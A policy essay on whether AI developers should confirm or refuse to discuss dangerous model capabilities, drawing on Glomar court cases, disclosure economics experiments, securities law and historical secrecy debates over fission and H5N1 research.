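The ruling whose facts most resemble a security breach at an AI developer concerns Google. In January 2010 the company announced that hackers had attacked it, mainly to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It began encrypting all Gmail traffic automatically. Google's chief legal officer wrote that the company was notifying other firms that might have been targets and was "working with the relevant U.S. authorities". On 4 February two newspapers reported that Google had contacted the National Security Agency (NSA) immediately after the attack. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and is also responsible for protecting the US government's systems.

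The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sent the NSA a request the same day. It asked for any agreement between the NSA and Google on cybersecurity, and all their communications about Gmail, including those about Google's earlier decision not to encrypt messages routinely. It also asked about any NSA role in Google's failure to encrypt services such as Google Docs. EPIC (2011) explained that an agreement could show that the NSA was developing technical standards that would make it easier to watch internet users. Google's users had an obvious interest in knowing whether the NSA might want to read their email as well as help secure it.

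In March the NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records. EPIC sued in September, and a judge deferred to the agency the following July, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. The D.C. Circuit also ruled for the NSA in May 2012.

The NSA defended its refusal with a declaration by Diane Janosek, an NSA official. She explained that the government depends heavily on commercial technology, so the NSA looks for weaknesses in the products the government buys and may act if it finds a serious one. If the NSA said whether it had been in touch with Google, people might infer whether it had investigated the attack, whether it thought government systems were in danger, and whether it had responded. The appeals court accepted this reasoning.

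EPIC reasonably objected that an unsolicited letter from Google to the NSA would reveal something about Google, but not what the NSA was doing. Brown (2012), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, answered that a letter in the agency's files is evidence of dealings between the two, whoever began them, and that such dealings are an NSA activity. This is a very broad view of an activity, since it includes merely receiving a letter.

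EPIC also argued that secrecy for spying should not extend to defending computers, especially when the NSA published security advice, including recommended settings for Gmail. Brown replied that the statute made no such distinction, and that the public advice did not reveal whether the NSA and Google had talked privately. A former director of the NSA had called collaboration with companies like Google "inevitable", but neither he nor the press reports could waive the agency's right to refuse. Finally, EPIC asked that the NSA at least search its files and release anything harmless. Brown thought this would be costly and meaningless, because the agency could not reveal what it found.

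Brown added that companies might hesitate to approach the NSA if they knew that anyone could find out, and the agency would then find it harder to protect government systems.

Suppose that thieves copy an AI developer's unreleased model and the developer asks the NSA for help. The NSA could refuse to confirm the contact for the reasons it gave about Google, but the case does not show that the developer could refuse to confirm the theft. Google had announced the attack, was warning other likely victims and had said that it was talking to the authorities. Only the NSA refused to answer, so the judges did not have to decide whether a company may keep quiet about a breach. For developers, the case better supports following Google's example of disclosing the attack while leaving the government's response confidential.

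An unusual statute also protected the NSA. Under section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law can require the agency to disclose its functions or activities. The NSA did not have to show that an answer would damage national security, because Congress had already decided that disclosing the agency's activities was potentially harmful. A developer has no such statute. Another government office that took the developer's call might not have one either, and would then need a different exemption to keep the call secret.

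Brown's argument about frightening companies away applies most directly to AI. A developer may well delay reporting a finding if it expects to read its report in a newspaper the next morning. But this is a prediction, and Google's behaviour gives it only limited support. Google volunteered that it was working with the authorities, just as Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered in December 2026 that they had told the government about their cryptographic findings. Companies seem to mind the public reading their reports much more than the public knowing that they made them. The risk of deterring companies is therefore a reason to keep the details of a report confidential, but only a weak reason to hide that a company contacted the government.

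### How often agencies refuse

Agencies do not generally publish how many Glomar responses they give. In 2022 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal group, asked every federal agency for its Glomar responses from fiscal years 2017 to 2021. *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses* reports that nearly 300 agencies and parts of agencies had answered by January 2024. They reported more than 5,000 Glomar responses, or about 1,000 a year, though almost two-thirds reported none.

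The NSA accounted for more than 2,700, followed by the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations with 608, the US Marshals Service with 282 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 202. The real total must be higher, because the FBI rejected the request and neither the CIA nor the State Department had properly answered it when the survey came out.

Outside the NSA, 79.2% of refusals cited the law enforcement exemption and 65.8% cited the personal privacy exemption (agencies can cite several at once). Most of these refusals had little to do with spying. A typical case might be a request for the investigative file on a named person. If the agency admitted to having a file, people would assume the person had done something wrong. Agencies cited the business information exemption only 112 times, in roughly one refusal in fifty. It usually protects information that companies have given to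 the government.

These numbers measure how common the practice has become, but not how often agencies abuse it. Few requesters go to court, and those who do sometimes win. *Court opinion issued Apr. 8, 2025* (Blutstein, 2025) reports that a judge rejected refusals by the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration to say whether they had investigated particular people. The Justice Department, which includes both agencies, had acknowledged the investigations in an affidavit filed in an old forfeiture case.

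### Do judges defer too much?

One of the sharpest recent arguments about deference arose from a request for CIA records. In 2014 the Senate's intelligence committee wrote that fourteen prisoners whom the CIA had moved to Guantánamo Bay in September 2006 "remained under the operational control of the CIA". James Connell, a lawyer for one of them, asked the agency for its records on what this control had involved in the five months after the move. The CIA released two documents that were already public, withheld a third, and refused to confirm or deny that it had any others.

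Connell thought the refusal was implausible because so much was already known from the Senate report, documents from other agencies, and testimony from the commander of the camp where the prisoners were held. Garcia (2024), in *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency*, declined to consider evidence from outside the CIA. He reasoned that requesters could otherwise use such evidence to get around the rule that only the agency itself, or someone above it, can make an official acknowledgment. Garcia also doubted that the evidence was as strong as Connell believed. The commander had never mentioned the CIA, and an agreement with the CIA gave the Defense Department control of the prisoners.

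Another appeals court had taken the opposite approach eight years earlier, in *Florez*. The son of a Cuban diplomat had asked for the CIA's records on his father, and the CIA refused to say whether it had any. While his appeal was pending, the FBI released files showing that it had followed the diplomat for more than a decade. The judges thought it absurd to ignore those files just because they came from a different agency, and sent the case back for reconsideration. The CIA then dropped its refusal, searched, and released records.

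The ACLU's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to adopt the *Florez* approach. It argued that the ruling against Connell makes judges ignore what everyone else can see. It also argued that an agency gains by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, because it need not search for them, list what it has found or defend each decision to withhold, while a requester may spend years in court to reach the point where an ordinary case begins. The ACLU counted 608 federal court decisions that mention Glomar, 455 of them from the previous fifteen years.

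In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in May 2025, the government argued that even if Connell could prove that the records existed, this would not show that the CIA could safely confirm it. It said that Congress had protected all intelligence sources and methods, including those that outsiders could work out for themselves, and that Connell had not disputed that an answer would reveal some. Quoting a 1985 Supreme Court decision, it added that the head of the CIA knows "the whole picture", while judges do not. The government answered the complaint that courts should read exemptions narrowly by saying that the Supreme Court had since asked for a "fair" reading instead. It also argued that the judges in *Florez* had merely called the FBI files relevant and had not ruled that the CIA must answer.

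According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 June 2025, which left both approaches in place. Less than three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit sided with six agencies that had refused to say whether they held surveillance records on 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. Millett (2025), in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, confirmed that an agency need not search before refusing, so it can refuse without knowing whether the records exist.

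The government is right that official confirmation can do harm that rumours do not. In one earlier case, the federal personnel office had said that a man living in Chile used to work for the CIA. Chile's government could treat that as a clerical error, but it would have had to respond if the CIA had said the same thing. This is a good reason to give outside evidence less weight than the agency's own words, but not to ignore it, because the agency can always explain what its confirmation would add to what people already know. In *Florez*, the CIA had sworn that an answer would harm national security, but it answered once it had to take the FBI's files into account, which suggests that the explanation sometimes fails.

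### From agency to company

The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies, so a reporter who asks one whether its unreleased model can design a pathogen has no right under the Act to a reply, or to a detailed affidavit justifying a refusal. Companies have long used their freedom not to answer. The Office of Government Information Services found that in 1911 the Boston and Maine Railroad would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its plans, and that Ford said the same in 1916 about rumours of a cheaper Model T.

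The best reason for an AI developer to owe more than Ford did is that a dangerous capability can hurt people who have never bought the product and have no other way to learn about it. A cheaper car might hurt a rival dealer, but nobody else. The developer's duty is narrower than an agency's because it covers dangers but not prices or launch dates. A company forced to discuss its test results may run fewer tests. That risk counts against requiring developers to publish everything, but much less against asking them to give a good reason when they refuse.

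The absence of a judge matters more. "Logical or plausible" is a low bar even in court, and almost any developer could clear it with a paragraph about bioterrorists. An agency that overreaches can at least lose, as the CIA did over drones. A developer that overreaches will usually hear no more about it. Deference is also harder to justify. A developer may well know more about its model than its critics do, just as the CIA's director knows more than a judge. But agencies answer to a President and to Congress, and, whatever other motives the CIA had for keeping quiet about its submarine, it was not preparing to sell shares. (Agencies have embarrassments to hide too. Phillippi's request was about pressure on journalists, which is hardly a military secret.)

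Even so, several of the rules make sense without a court. A developer should ask whether confirming or denying that a finding exists would itself do harm, separately from whether the details would. Often the equivalent of a "no number, no list" response would be enough. For example, the company could say that it has dangerous findings in biology and will not describe them.

The burden of justification should also stay with the developer that refuses to answer. A published policy could easily do the job of Wright's public affidavit by explaining, in as much detail as is safe, who might misuse a bare yes or no and how. The policy could list the subjects it covers, as the CIA's website lists ten on which the agency will neither confirm nor deny having records. If part of the reason for refusing is commercial, the developer should say so in the policy.

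Official acknowledgment should bind a developer more tightly than it binds the CIA. The State Department's remark about Khashoggi did not bind the intelligence agencies because they answered to different people, but a company's departments all answer to the same chief executive. If she tells investors that the new model can break into banks, the press office cannot keep refusing to say whether the model has dangerous cyber abilities, though it may still decline to say which banks. A developer also should not follow the rule in *Connell* and disregard what outsiders have shown. Once independent researchers have publicly demonstrated a capability, the company has to explain how confirming it would help attackers further. Sometimes it would, for example if attackers doubt the researchers and would not try to use the capability without the company's confirmation.

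Two of the agencies' privileges should not extend to AI developers. First, an agency may refuse to answer without searching for records, because it could not report the result anyway. A developer has to run its tests even if it will never discuss them, because it needs the results to choose the right safeguards. Second, judges do not weigh the public benefit of an answer against the risk to national security, though they do weigh it against personal privacy. A developer should weigh the benefit against the security risk, because the people in danger may need the answer to protect themselves, and a plausible account of what an attacker might learn is not a good enough reason to withhold it.

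## What does a refusal to answer tell the audience?

A refusal to answer protects a secret only if the speaker also refuses when there is no secret, a principle reflected in the US Navy's rule for its ships. A short calculation shows how much protection a developer loses by making exceptions.

### How much a refusal reveals

Suppose a developer has tested 100 models and 20 of them can design a pathogen. A reporter who knows this proportion, but none of the results, should start out 20% confident that any particular model is dangerous. This starting belief is q = 0.2. The developer refuses to answer about all 20 dangerous models and a share, r, of the 80 harmless ones. It truthfully says no about the rest.

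If r = 0.5, the reporter hears 60 refusals, 20 about dangerous models and 40 about harmless ones. When she hears one of them, the chance that it concerns a dangerous model is 20 in 60, or 33%. For any q and r, her belief after a refusal should be:

q / (q + (1 − q)r)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a finding exists, in which case the developer always refuses. The bottom is that same chance plus the chance that there is no finding and the developer refuses anyway.

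| Share of harmless models refused (r) | Refusals about dangerous models | Refusals about harmless models | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The reporter learns nothing from a refusal when r is 1, and everything when r is 0. Rare exceptions to a policy of refusing do little damage, since at r = 0.9 a refusal raises her estimate of the chance of a dangerous finding only to 22%. But a company that usually denies having such a finding, and only occasionally refuses to answer, hides very little by refusing.

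Exceptions to a policy of neither confirming nor denying findings are riskier than they look, because companies don't make them at random. A company is most tempted to break the policy when a false rumour is spreading fast and a denial would help most. If it denies that rumour but refuses to comment on the next big one, reporters will compare the refusal with the earlier denial rather than with its silence in quieter weeks.

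The reporter also has to guess r from what the company has said before. US judges hold an agency to its earlier confirmations, but a listener will also take a company's earlier denials into account. If a developer has announced clean results for years, adopting a new policy won't immediately make its refusals uninformative, because people will keep interpreting them in light of the old policy.

The formula assumes that the developer never confirms a finding, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both confirmed serious ones. Suppose a developer confirms 10 of its 20 dangerous models and refuses to answer about the other 10 and all 80 harmless ones. Only 10 of its 90 refusals then concern dangerous models, so a refusal should lower the reporter's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to 11%. That lower estimate would be badly misleading if the developer confirmed its milder findings and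 refused to answer about the worst. A refusal reveals nothing about whether a finding exists only when the developer is equally likely to refuse either way.

### Why silence unravels

Economists approached this problem by asking whether sellers would reveal the quality of their goods voluntarily. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can keep quiet but can't lie will end up revealing almost everything. Farina and Leccese call this the unraveling principle in *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025).

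Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5, each equally common, and a seller can either prove his number at no cost or say nothing. If they all said nothing, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their numbers. That leaves the 1s, 2s and 3s, whose average is 2, so the 3s show theirs as well. Buyers then assume that silent sellers average 1.5, so the 2s show theirs too. Only the 1s stay silent, so buyers can infer that any silent seller has a 1.

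Developers with clean test results face the same temptation, because each gains by publishing them. Each publication makes the developers who stay silent look worse, so r gradually falls towards 0 even though no one decided to give up secrecy.

The drift is less clear-cut for AI than for ordinary goods, because a dangerous capability is good news to some people. A model that can break into well-defended computers may alarm the public but impress investors, who could take silence as a sign that the model is weak. The company may then feel pressure both to confirm the capability and to deny it.

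Unravelling depends on each seller seeing his own result before deciding whether to disclose it. The Navy avoided it by giving every ship the same order, so the captain of a ship without nuclear weapons could not choose to say so. A developer could do the same by setting its policy before the tests begin and applying it to its sales staff as well as its press office.

### When the speaker may have nothing to report

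The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that listeners need not assume the worst from silence if they can't tell whether the speaker has any information to give.

Suppose there are ten sellers, and five of them don't know the quality of their goods. The other five do, and their goods rate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The uninformed sellers have to stay silent, and their goods average 3. If the sellers with a 1 and a 2 also stay silent, the average among all seven silent sellers is about 2.6, which is better than either could get by telling the truth. These two can stay silent indefinitely because buyers can't tell them from the uninformed sellers, while the sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 still speak. Farina and Leccese cite two laboratory studies in which the speaker might know nothing, and the results were consistent with the theory.

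Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer has tested for a dangerous ability. If Anthropic says nothing about such an ability in its partly tested Model 2, for instance, the reason could be that nobody has looked for it.

A developer should not rely on public doubt about whether it ran a test to hide what it found, because the easiest way to preserve that doubt is to test less, or to leave people unsure whether it tests at all. The doubt also disappears when a company promises to test every major model, as the leading developers more or less have. Anthropic removed it when it confirmed that the US government was testing its models for nuclear risks. Anthropic could still refuse to discuss the findings without revealing them, because it published none of the results, good or bad.

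### People trust silence too much

The theory assumes that listeners are suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game much like the sellers' one. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or sent nothing, and the receiver guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders showed high numbers and held back low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, at least when nobody told them how earlier rounds had turned out.

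Farina and Leccese ran a close copy of the version without feedback at the University of Maryland in 2022, with 60 students who kept the same role for 50 rounds. A sender earned 110 units if the receiver guessed 5, earned about 57 for a guess of 3, and lost about 29 for a guess of 1, with 200 units worth a dollar. Senders showed 95% of 5s, 92% of 4s and 73% of 3s, but only 29% of 2s and 6% of 1s. At these rates, the hidden numbers would average about 1.8. For hidden numbers, receivers guessed close to 3, which would have been the best guess if senders had hidden numbers at random.

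Senders disclose much more with experience. According to Farina and Leccese, senders came close to disclosing everything when Jin and colleagues gave players continuous feedback and had them switch roles.

If this carries over to AI, different audiences will interpret the same refusal differently. A foreign intelligence service that has followed a developer for years resembles an experienced player, and can work out roughly how often the company refuses when it has nothing to hide. Someone who reads one news story about the company resembles a player in the first round. A selective refusal may therefore reveal the secret to a capable attacker while leaving the public calm, which is the opposite of its intended effect.

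The comparison has limits. The students earned only $19 on average, including the fee for turning up, and nobody told them what silence usually meant. Most people hear about a developer's refusal through journalists, who are quick to suggest that it means yes.

### Refusing on one test out of many

Developers usually publish many results together, so a refusal will often appear alongside results that show no danger. Farina and Leccese studied a simple form of this in a second version of their game, with another 60 students. Each sender had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither. In theory, a sender who shows only one number must be hiding a 1, because anyone with a better number would have shown it.

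Senders seem to have expected receivers to reason this way. They disclosed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% in the one-number game, and when asked, they predicted that receivers would be more suspicious of anything they withheld. But receivers were no more suspicious than before. Their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, though the disclosure rates imply a true average of about 1.9.

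So a developer might leave a single conspicuous gap without arousing suspicion for a while, at least among the general public. But a careful reader will learn something from the refusal unless the developer chose what to withhold without regard to the result. The developer can show that it chose this way by naming the subject before it runs the tests and then refusing to answer on that subject for every model, including small ones that nobody suspects of having the capability. Anthropic's nuclear policy came close to this in 2025.

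Biology would be much harder. Anthropic has published biology scores for one model after another, so if it declined to give them for the next, readers would reasonably treat r as close to 0. OpenAI would have the same trouble in cybersecurity after its announcements about Astra. Either company could still change its policy, but it would have to announce the change before it had results to hide, and even then people would distrust its refusals for a while.

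Published results can also reveal a hidden one. Suppose a developer refuses to say whether its model can design a pathogen but reports that the model far outscores human experts on a virology exam. The reporter should raise her estimate of q before she asks her question. She learns nothing more from a perfectly consistent refusal, but she still has what she inferred from the exam score. To keep one result secret, a developer may therefore have to withhold several harmless, closely related ones.

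### The price of a consistent refusal

In the example of 100 models, the developer gives up 80 truthful reassurances to protect 20 secrets. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the developer would give up 99 reassurances to protect one secret. Much of the burden falls on the public, because people go on worrying about models that the developer knows are harmless. Under such a policy, Reflection could not have published the reassuring result of its small virus trial.

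As models improve and q rises, a developer that refuses to answer gives up fewer chances to reassure people, but it also gains less. Even if it refuses every time, the reporter keeps the belief she started with, so if she was already 90% sure that the model was dangerous, she still will be. The policy therefore works best when people have little reason to suspect danger, which is also when it withholds the most good news.

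The US Supreme Court heard a version of this complaint in *Basic v. Levinson*, a lawsuit over a company's denials of merger rumours. According to the transcript, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked the company's lawyer, Joel Sternman, what was wrong with a simple "no comment". He made the fair point that encouraging companies to say this when nothing was going on would do investors a disservice.

### "No comment" in securities law

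The client, Basic Incorporated, made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976 its representatives discussed a possible merger with Combustion Engineering. During 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial, for between about $20 and just over $30 a share, sued.

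They relied on Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. Basic argued that merger talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Justice Harry Blackmun rejected this in his 1988 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and wrote that whether talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. He sent the case back to a lower court to apply that test.

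In footnote 17, Blackmun wrote that silence is not misleading under the rule unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" is "generally the functional equivalent of silence". He accepted that investors may well take "no comment" as an admission if companies truthfully deny rumours when nothing is happening and say "no comment" when they are in talks. This policy is the bottom row of the table, where r is 0. He noted that companies could adopt other policies but declined to recommend one.

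*Silence, and Truth, Is Golden*, a Los Angeles Times commentary published that March, called the footnote a loophole for managers but predicted that people would probably take even a "no comment" as confirmation. Denials may not have worked much better. Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, pointed out that Basic's shares had kept reaching record highs despite its three denials, and suspected that many investors had not believed the company.

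The legal scholar Langevoort (2025) dismisses the footnote's rule on silence as "pure dicta", meaning a remark the Court did not need to decide the case. He argues that the Court borrowed the rule from a case about insider trading, which raises different problems from a company's public statements. But the Court adopted the rule in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), where Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Court that the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification.

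A developer that says "we do not discuss our models' biological capabilities" has probably stayed silent in the legal sense. A developer that says its model passed a dozen biology tests, but omits a thirteenth with an alarming result, comes much closer to a half-truth. So does one that warns investors that its models might one day acquire a dangerous ability when its own tests have already found one.

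A selective refusal may also carry some legal risk. Sotomayor defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no "special significance". If a developer has announced a clean result for every previous model and then declines to comment on the latest, shareholders could argue that its silence was significant. They might not win, given how the Court treated "no comment" in *Basic*, but they would have a much weaker argument against a developer that always refuses.

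These rules now matter more to the leading developers. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the company warned of security failures and of liabilities that insurance might not cover. *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company then raised a record $81.3 billion. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, put its value at $1.5 trillion when trading began in November.

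OpenAI is further behind. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that it had filed confidential paperwork by 8 June, and in early September Axios described it as still in the earlier stages. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* explains that the company had not decided when to go public but announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. It preferred confirming the news to refusing to comment on a rumour.

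"No comment" protects a company less in a registration statement than in a press interview. Sotomayor contrasted Rule 10b-5 with a separate law that makes a company liable for leaving out material facts it must include in a registration statement. A false denial also becomes much more expensive once the company's shares are trading. *Basic* allowed courts to presume that people who trade on a large public market have relied on the company's public statements, because the share price reflects them. Thousands of shareholders can therefore sue together over one lie without each proving that they heard it.

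A listed developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer "no comment" on everything, which would raise r and make its refusals less revealing. Its sales staff and investors will still want to hear about every clean result. Securities law doesn't determine whose preference should prevail, because it protects people who trade shares. It gives no right to a warning to people the model could harm who have never owned shares in the company.

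## When is the bare fact of a capability dangerous to reveal?

A developer that never says whether its models are dangerous can't reassure people in the many cases where they are safe, so it needs good reason to think that merely confirming a dangerous capability would do harm. If only the details would help an attacker, the developer could confirm the capability and withhold the details.

Sometimes merely confirming a capability is dangerous. An attacker may have a laboratory, some money and several half-formed plans. If a developer confirms that its model has made one of those plans work, the attacker learns that the goal is achievable, which he may have doubted. He can drop the other plans, and he will find it easier to persuade backers to fund this one.

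How much an attacker learns from a yes depends on the question. Most attackers already expect a yes to "Can your model help with biology?", but a yes to "Has your model found a way to make this particular virus spread through the air?" is itself a research result. A narrow enough question already contains the content of the finding, so a one-word answer gives away both that content and the fact that the capability exists.

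The danger also depends on how convincing the proof is. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, a guide for people who find gaps in DNA order screening, warns that showing a threat in practice may create a greater information hazard than describing it in theory. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out a Critical ability in Astra was weaker proof than its September account of successful attacks.

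### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Before the Second World War, physicists argued about whether to reveal that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had worried since 1933 about such a reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms could be split. Nobody yet knew whether splitting them released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep the answer secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret*.

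By mid-March Fermi and Szilard's group in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had both detected the neutrons. The New York group asked its journal to hold back its papers. Joliot's group published, and when Szilard's friends asked it to delay its next results, it refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared that coming second would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

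The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, even though it did not explain how to build a bomb. In response, a British physicist warned his government, and scientists in Germany wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

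A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but withheld it after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. So a detail was worth keeping secret a year after the general possibility had become public.

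According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940. By that summer, he was screening American papers on fission. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics, as The New York Review of Books recounts. He guessed correctly that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start one. It is unclear how much difference the letter made. Because American physicists had published freely for years, their sudden silence was close to a confirmation that the project existed.

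### What others learned from Hiroshima

In August 1945 the British were holding ten German physicists at Farm Hall and secretly recording them. When the prisoners heard about the atomic bomb, Werner Heisenberg at first suspected a bluff. Later that evening he told his colleague Otto Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, because he had never believed that anyone could get it pure. He then estimated that it would take about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that he used the wrong method and also made an arithmetic error, since his own figures gave 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. By 14 August he was presenting the outlines of a proper calculation to the others.

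Heisenberg had known a few general principles for years but had apparently never done this calculation. Once he knew that someone had built a bomb, he worked out the outlines of it in about a week. But he had also learned how powerful the explosion was, and the calculation still left him far from able to build a bomb. The hard part was separating the uranium, and he couldn't learn how to do that from the news about Hiroshima.

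Stalin's reaction to the atomic bombings of Japan shows how revealing a capability can increase a rival's spending on it. Carnegie Corporation (1995), describing a history by David Holloway, recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs had told Moscow in advance that the Americans planned to test a bomb and use it on Japan, but Stalin did not grasp the importance of this. After the bombings he told Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, "Ask for whatever you like." He may have become convinced that a bomb would work, or been alarmed that a rival had one. Either way, a developer's confirmation would be much less persuasive than the destruction of a city, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

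### The bird flu papers

In the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, the bare fact of the capability was public from the start. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records that he called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method.

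The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether journals should print the two papers. The board, which had no legal power over the journals (Epstein, 2025), recommended printing the general conclusions but not the methods (NIH, 2011). It wanted the conclusions published because nobody had previously known whether H5N1 could become able to spread this way among mammals, and health officials needed to prepare.

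In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for them in wild birds. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help an attacker, and that surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. They voted against publishing even the paper's conclusions, though the main result had already been in the news for months.

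Another reason for the reversal was that nobody could carry out the board's compromise, although it was sensible. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

The wild virus was also a threat, and it would mutate at the same rate whatever the journals printed. Announcing that it could become airborne gave health officials more time to prepare. Human attackers are different, because an announcement can help them as well as defenders act sooner.

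### Months of exposure

A simple model with invented numbers shows how to compare the two effects. Suppose a developer discovers that AI makes a new kind of attack possible. Exposure is the number of months between when attackers discover how to carry it out and when defenders have a fix.

| What the developer does | Attackers succeed | Defenders have a fix | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Month 24 | Month 60 | 36 months |
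| Announces it, and defenders can work faster | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Announces it, but nothing can speed up a defence | Month 12 | Month 60 | 48 months |
| Warns only the defenders, who keep it secret | Month 24 | Month 18 | None |

Attackers always gain 12 months from the announcement, while defenders gain 42 months in the second row and none in the third. An announcement reduces exposure if defenders gain more time than attackers, so here the developer should announce if announcing would bring the fix before month 48.

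This assumes that attackers would eventually discover the attack without help. If there is only a one-in-four chance that any of them would, the expected exposure from saying nothing falls to a quarter of 36 months, or 9 months. Announcing is still better if the fix arrives in month 18, but only by three months, and it does more harm than good if the fix arrives after month 21. A developer that is confident it can keep the finding secret but unsure how soon defenders will have a fix therefore has a reasonable argument for silence.

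The model treats every month of exposure as equally bad, although a month of exposure to an engineered pandemic is far worse than a month of exposure to a browser flaw. It also understates the difficulty of private warnings, which work only if the people who can build the defence are few enough to keep a secret. The flu board could not arrange even that kind of limited sharing.

### Who is listening

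How much time attackers gain from learning that a capability exists depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, draw a practical rule from similar reasoning. Scientists can share facts that are easy to rediscover if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them already. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy fact may be risky to share, because many of them would never think of it themselves.

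Lewis and colleagues also give two examples in which attackers learned no technique. Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols renouncing biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and al-Qaeda started its own programme in response to American worry about bioterrorism. If these accounts are right, saying that something is frightening can be enough to make others pursue it.

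Shevlane and Dafoe argue that defenders can usually fix a weakness more easily in software than in other fields. A programmer can often write a patch in weeks and send it to users automatically, but there is still no vaccine for HIV. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too many habits from software security, where openness usually helps defenders.

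That discussion concerns published research, however, and a bare confirmation gives attackers and defenders much less to use. It mainly warns people that the danger exists. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a warning is redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, because defenders already know about it. Attackers presumably know about it too. So a bare confirmation has large effects, good or bad, only when it is a surprise, and a developer that confirms what everyone suspects risks little.

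A warning published without details can also be wrong. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. This left few laboratories able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories later tested samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about how different the toxin was and how well antitoxins worked. A developer that confirms a frightening finding but lets nobody examine it can raise a false alarm in the same way. This is a reason for the developer to give outside evaluators the details even when it tells the public only that the capability exists.

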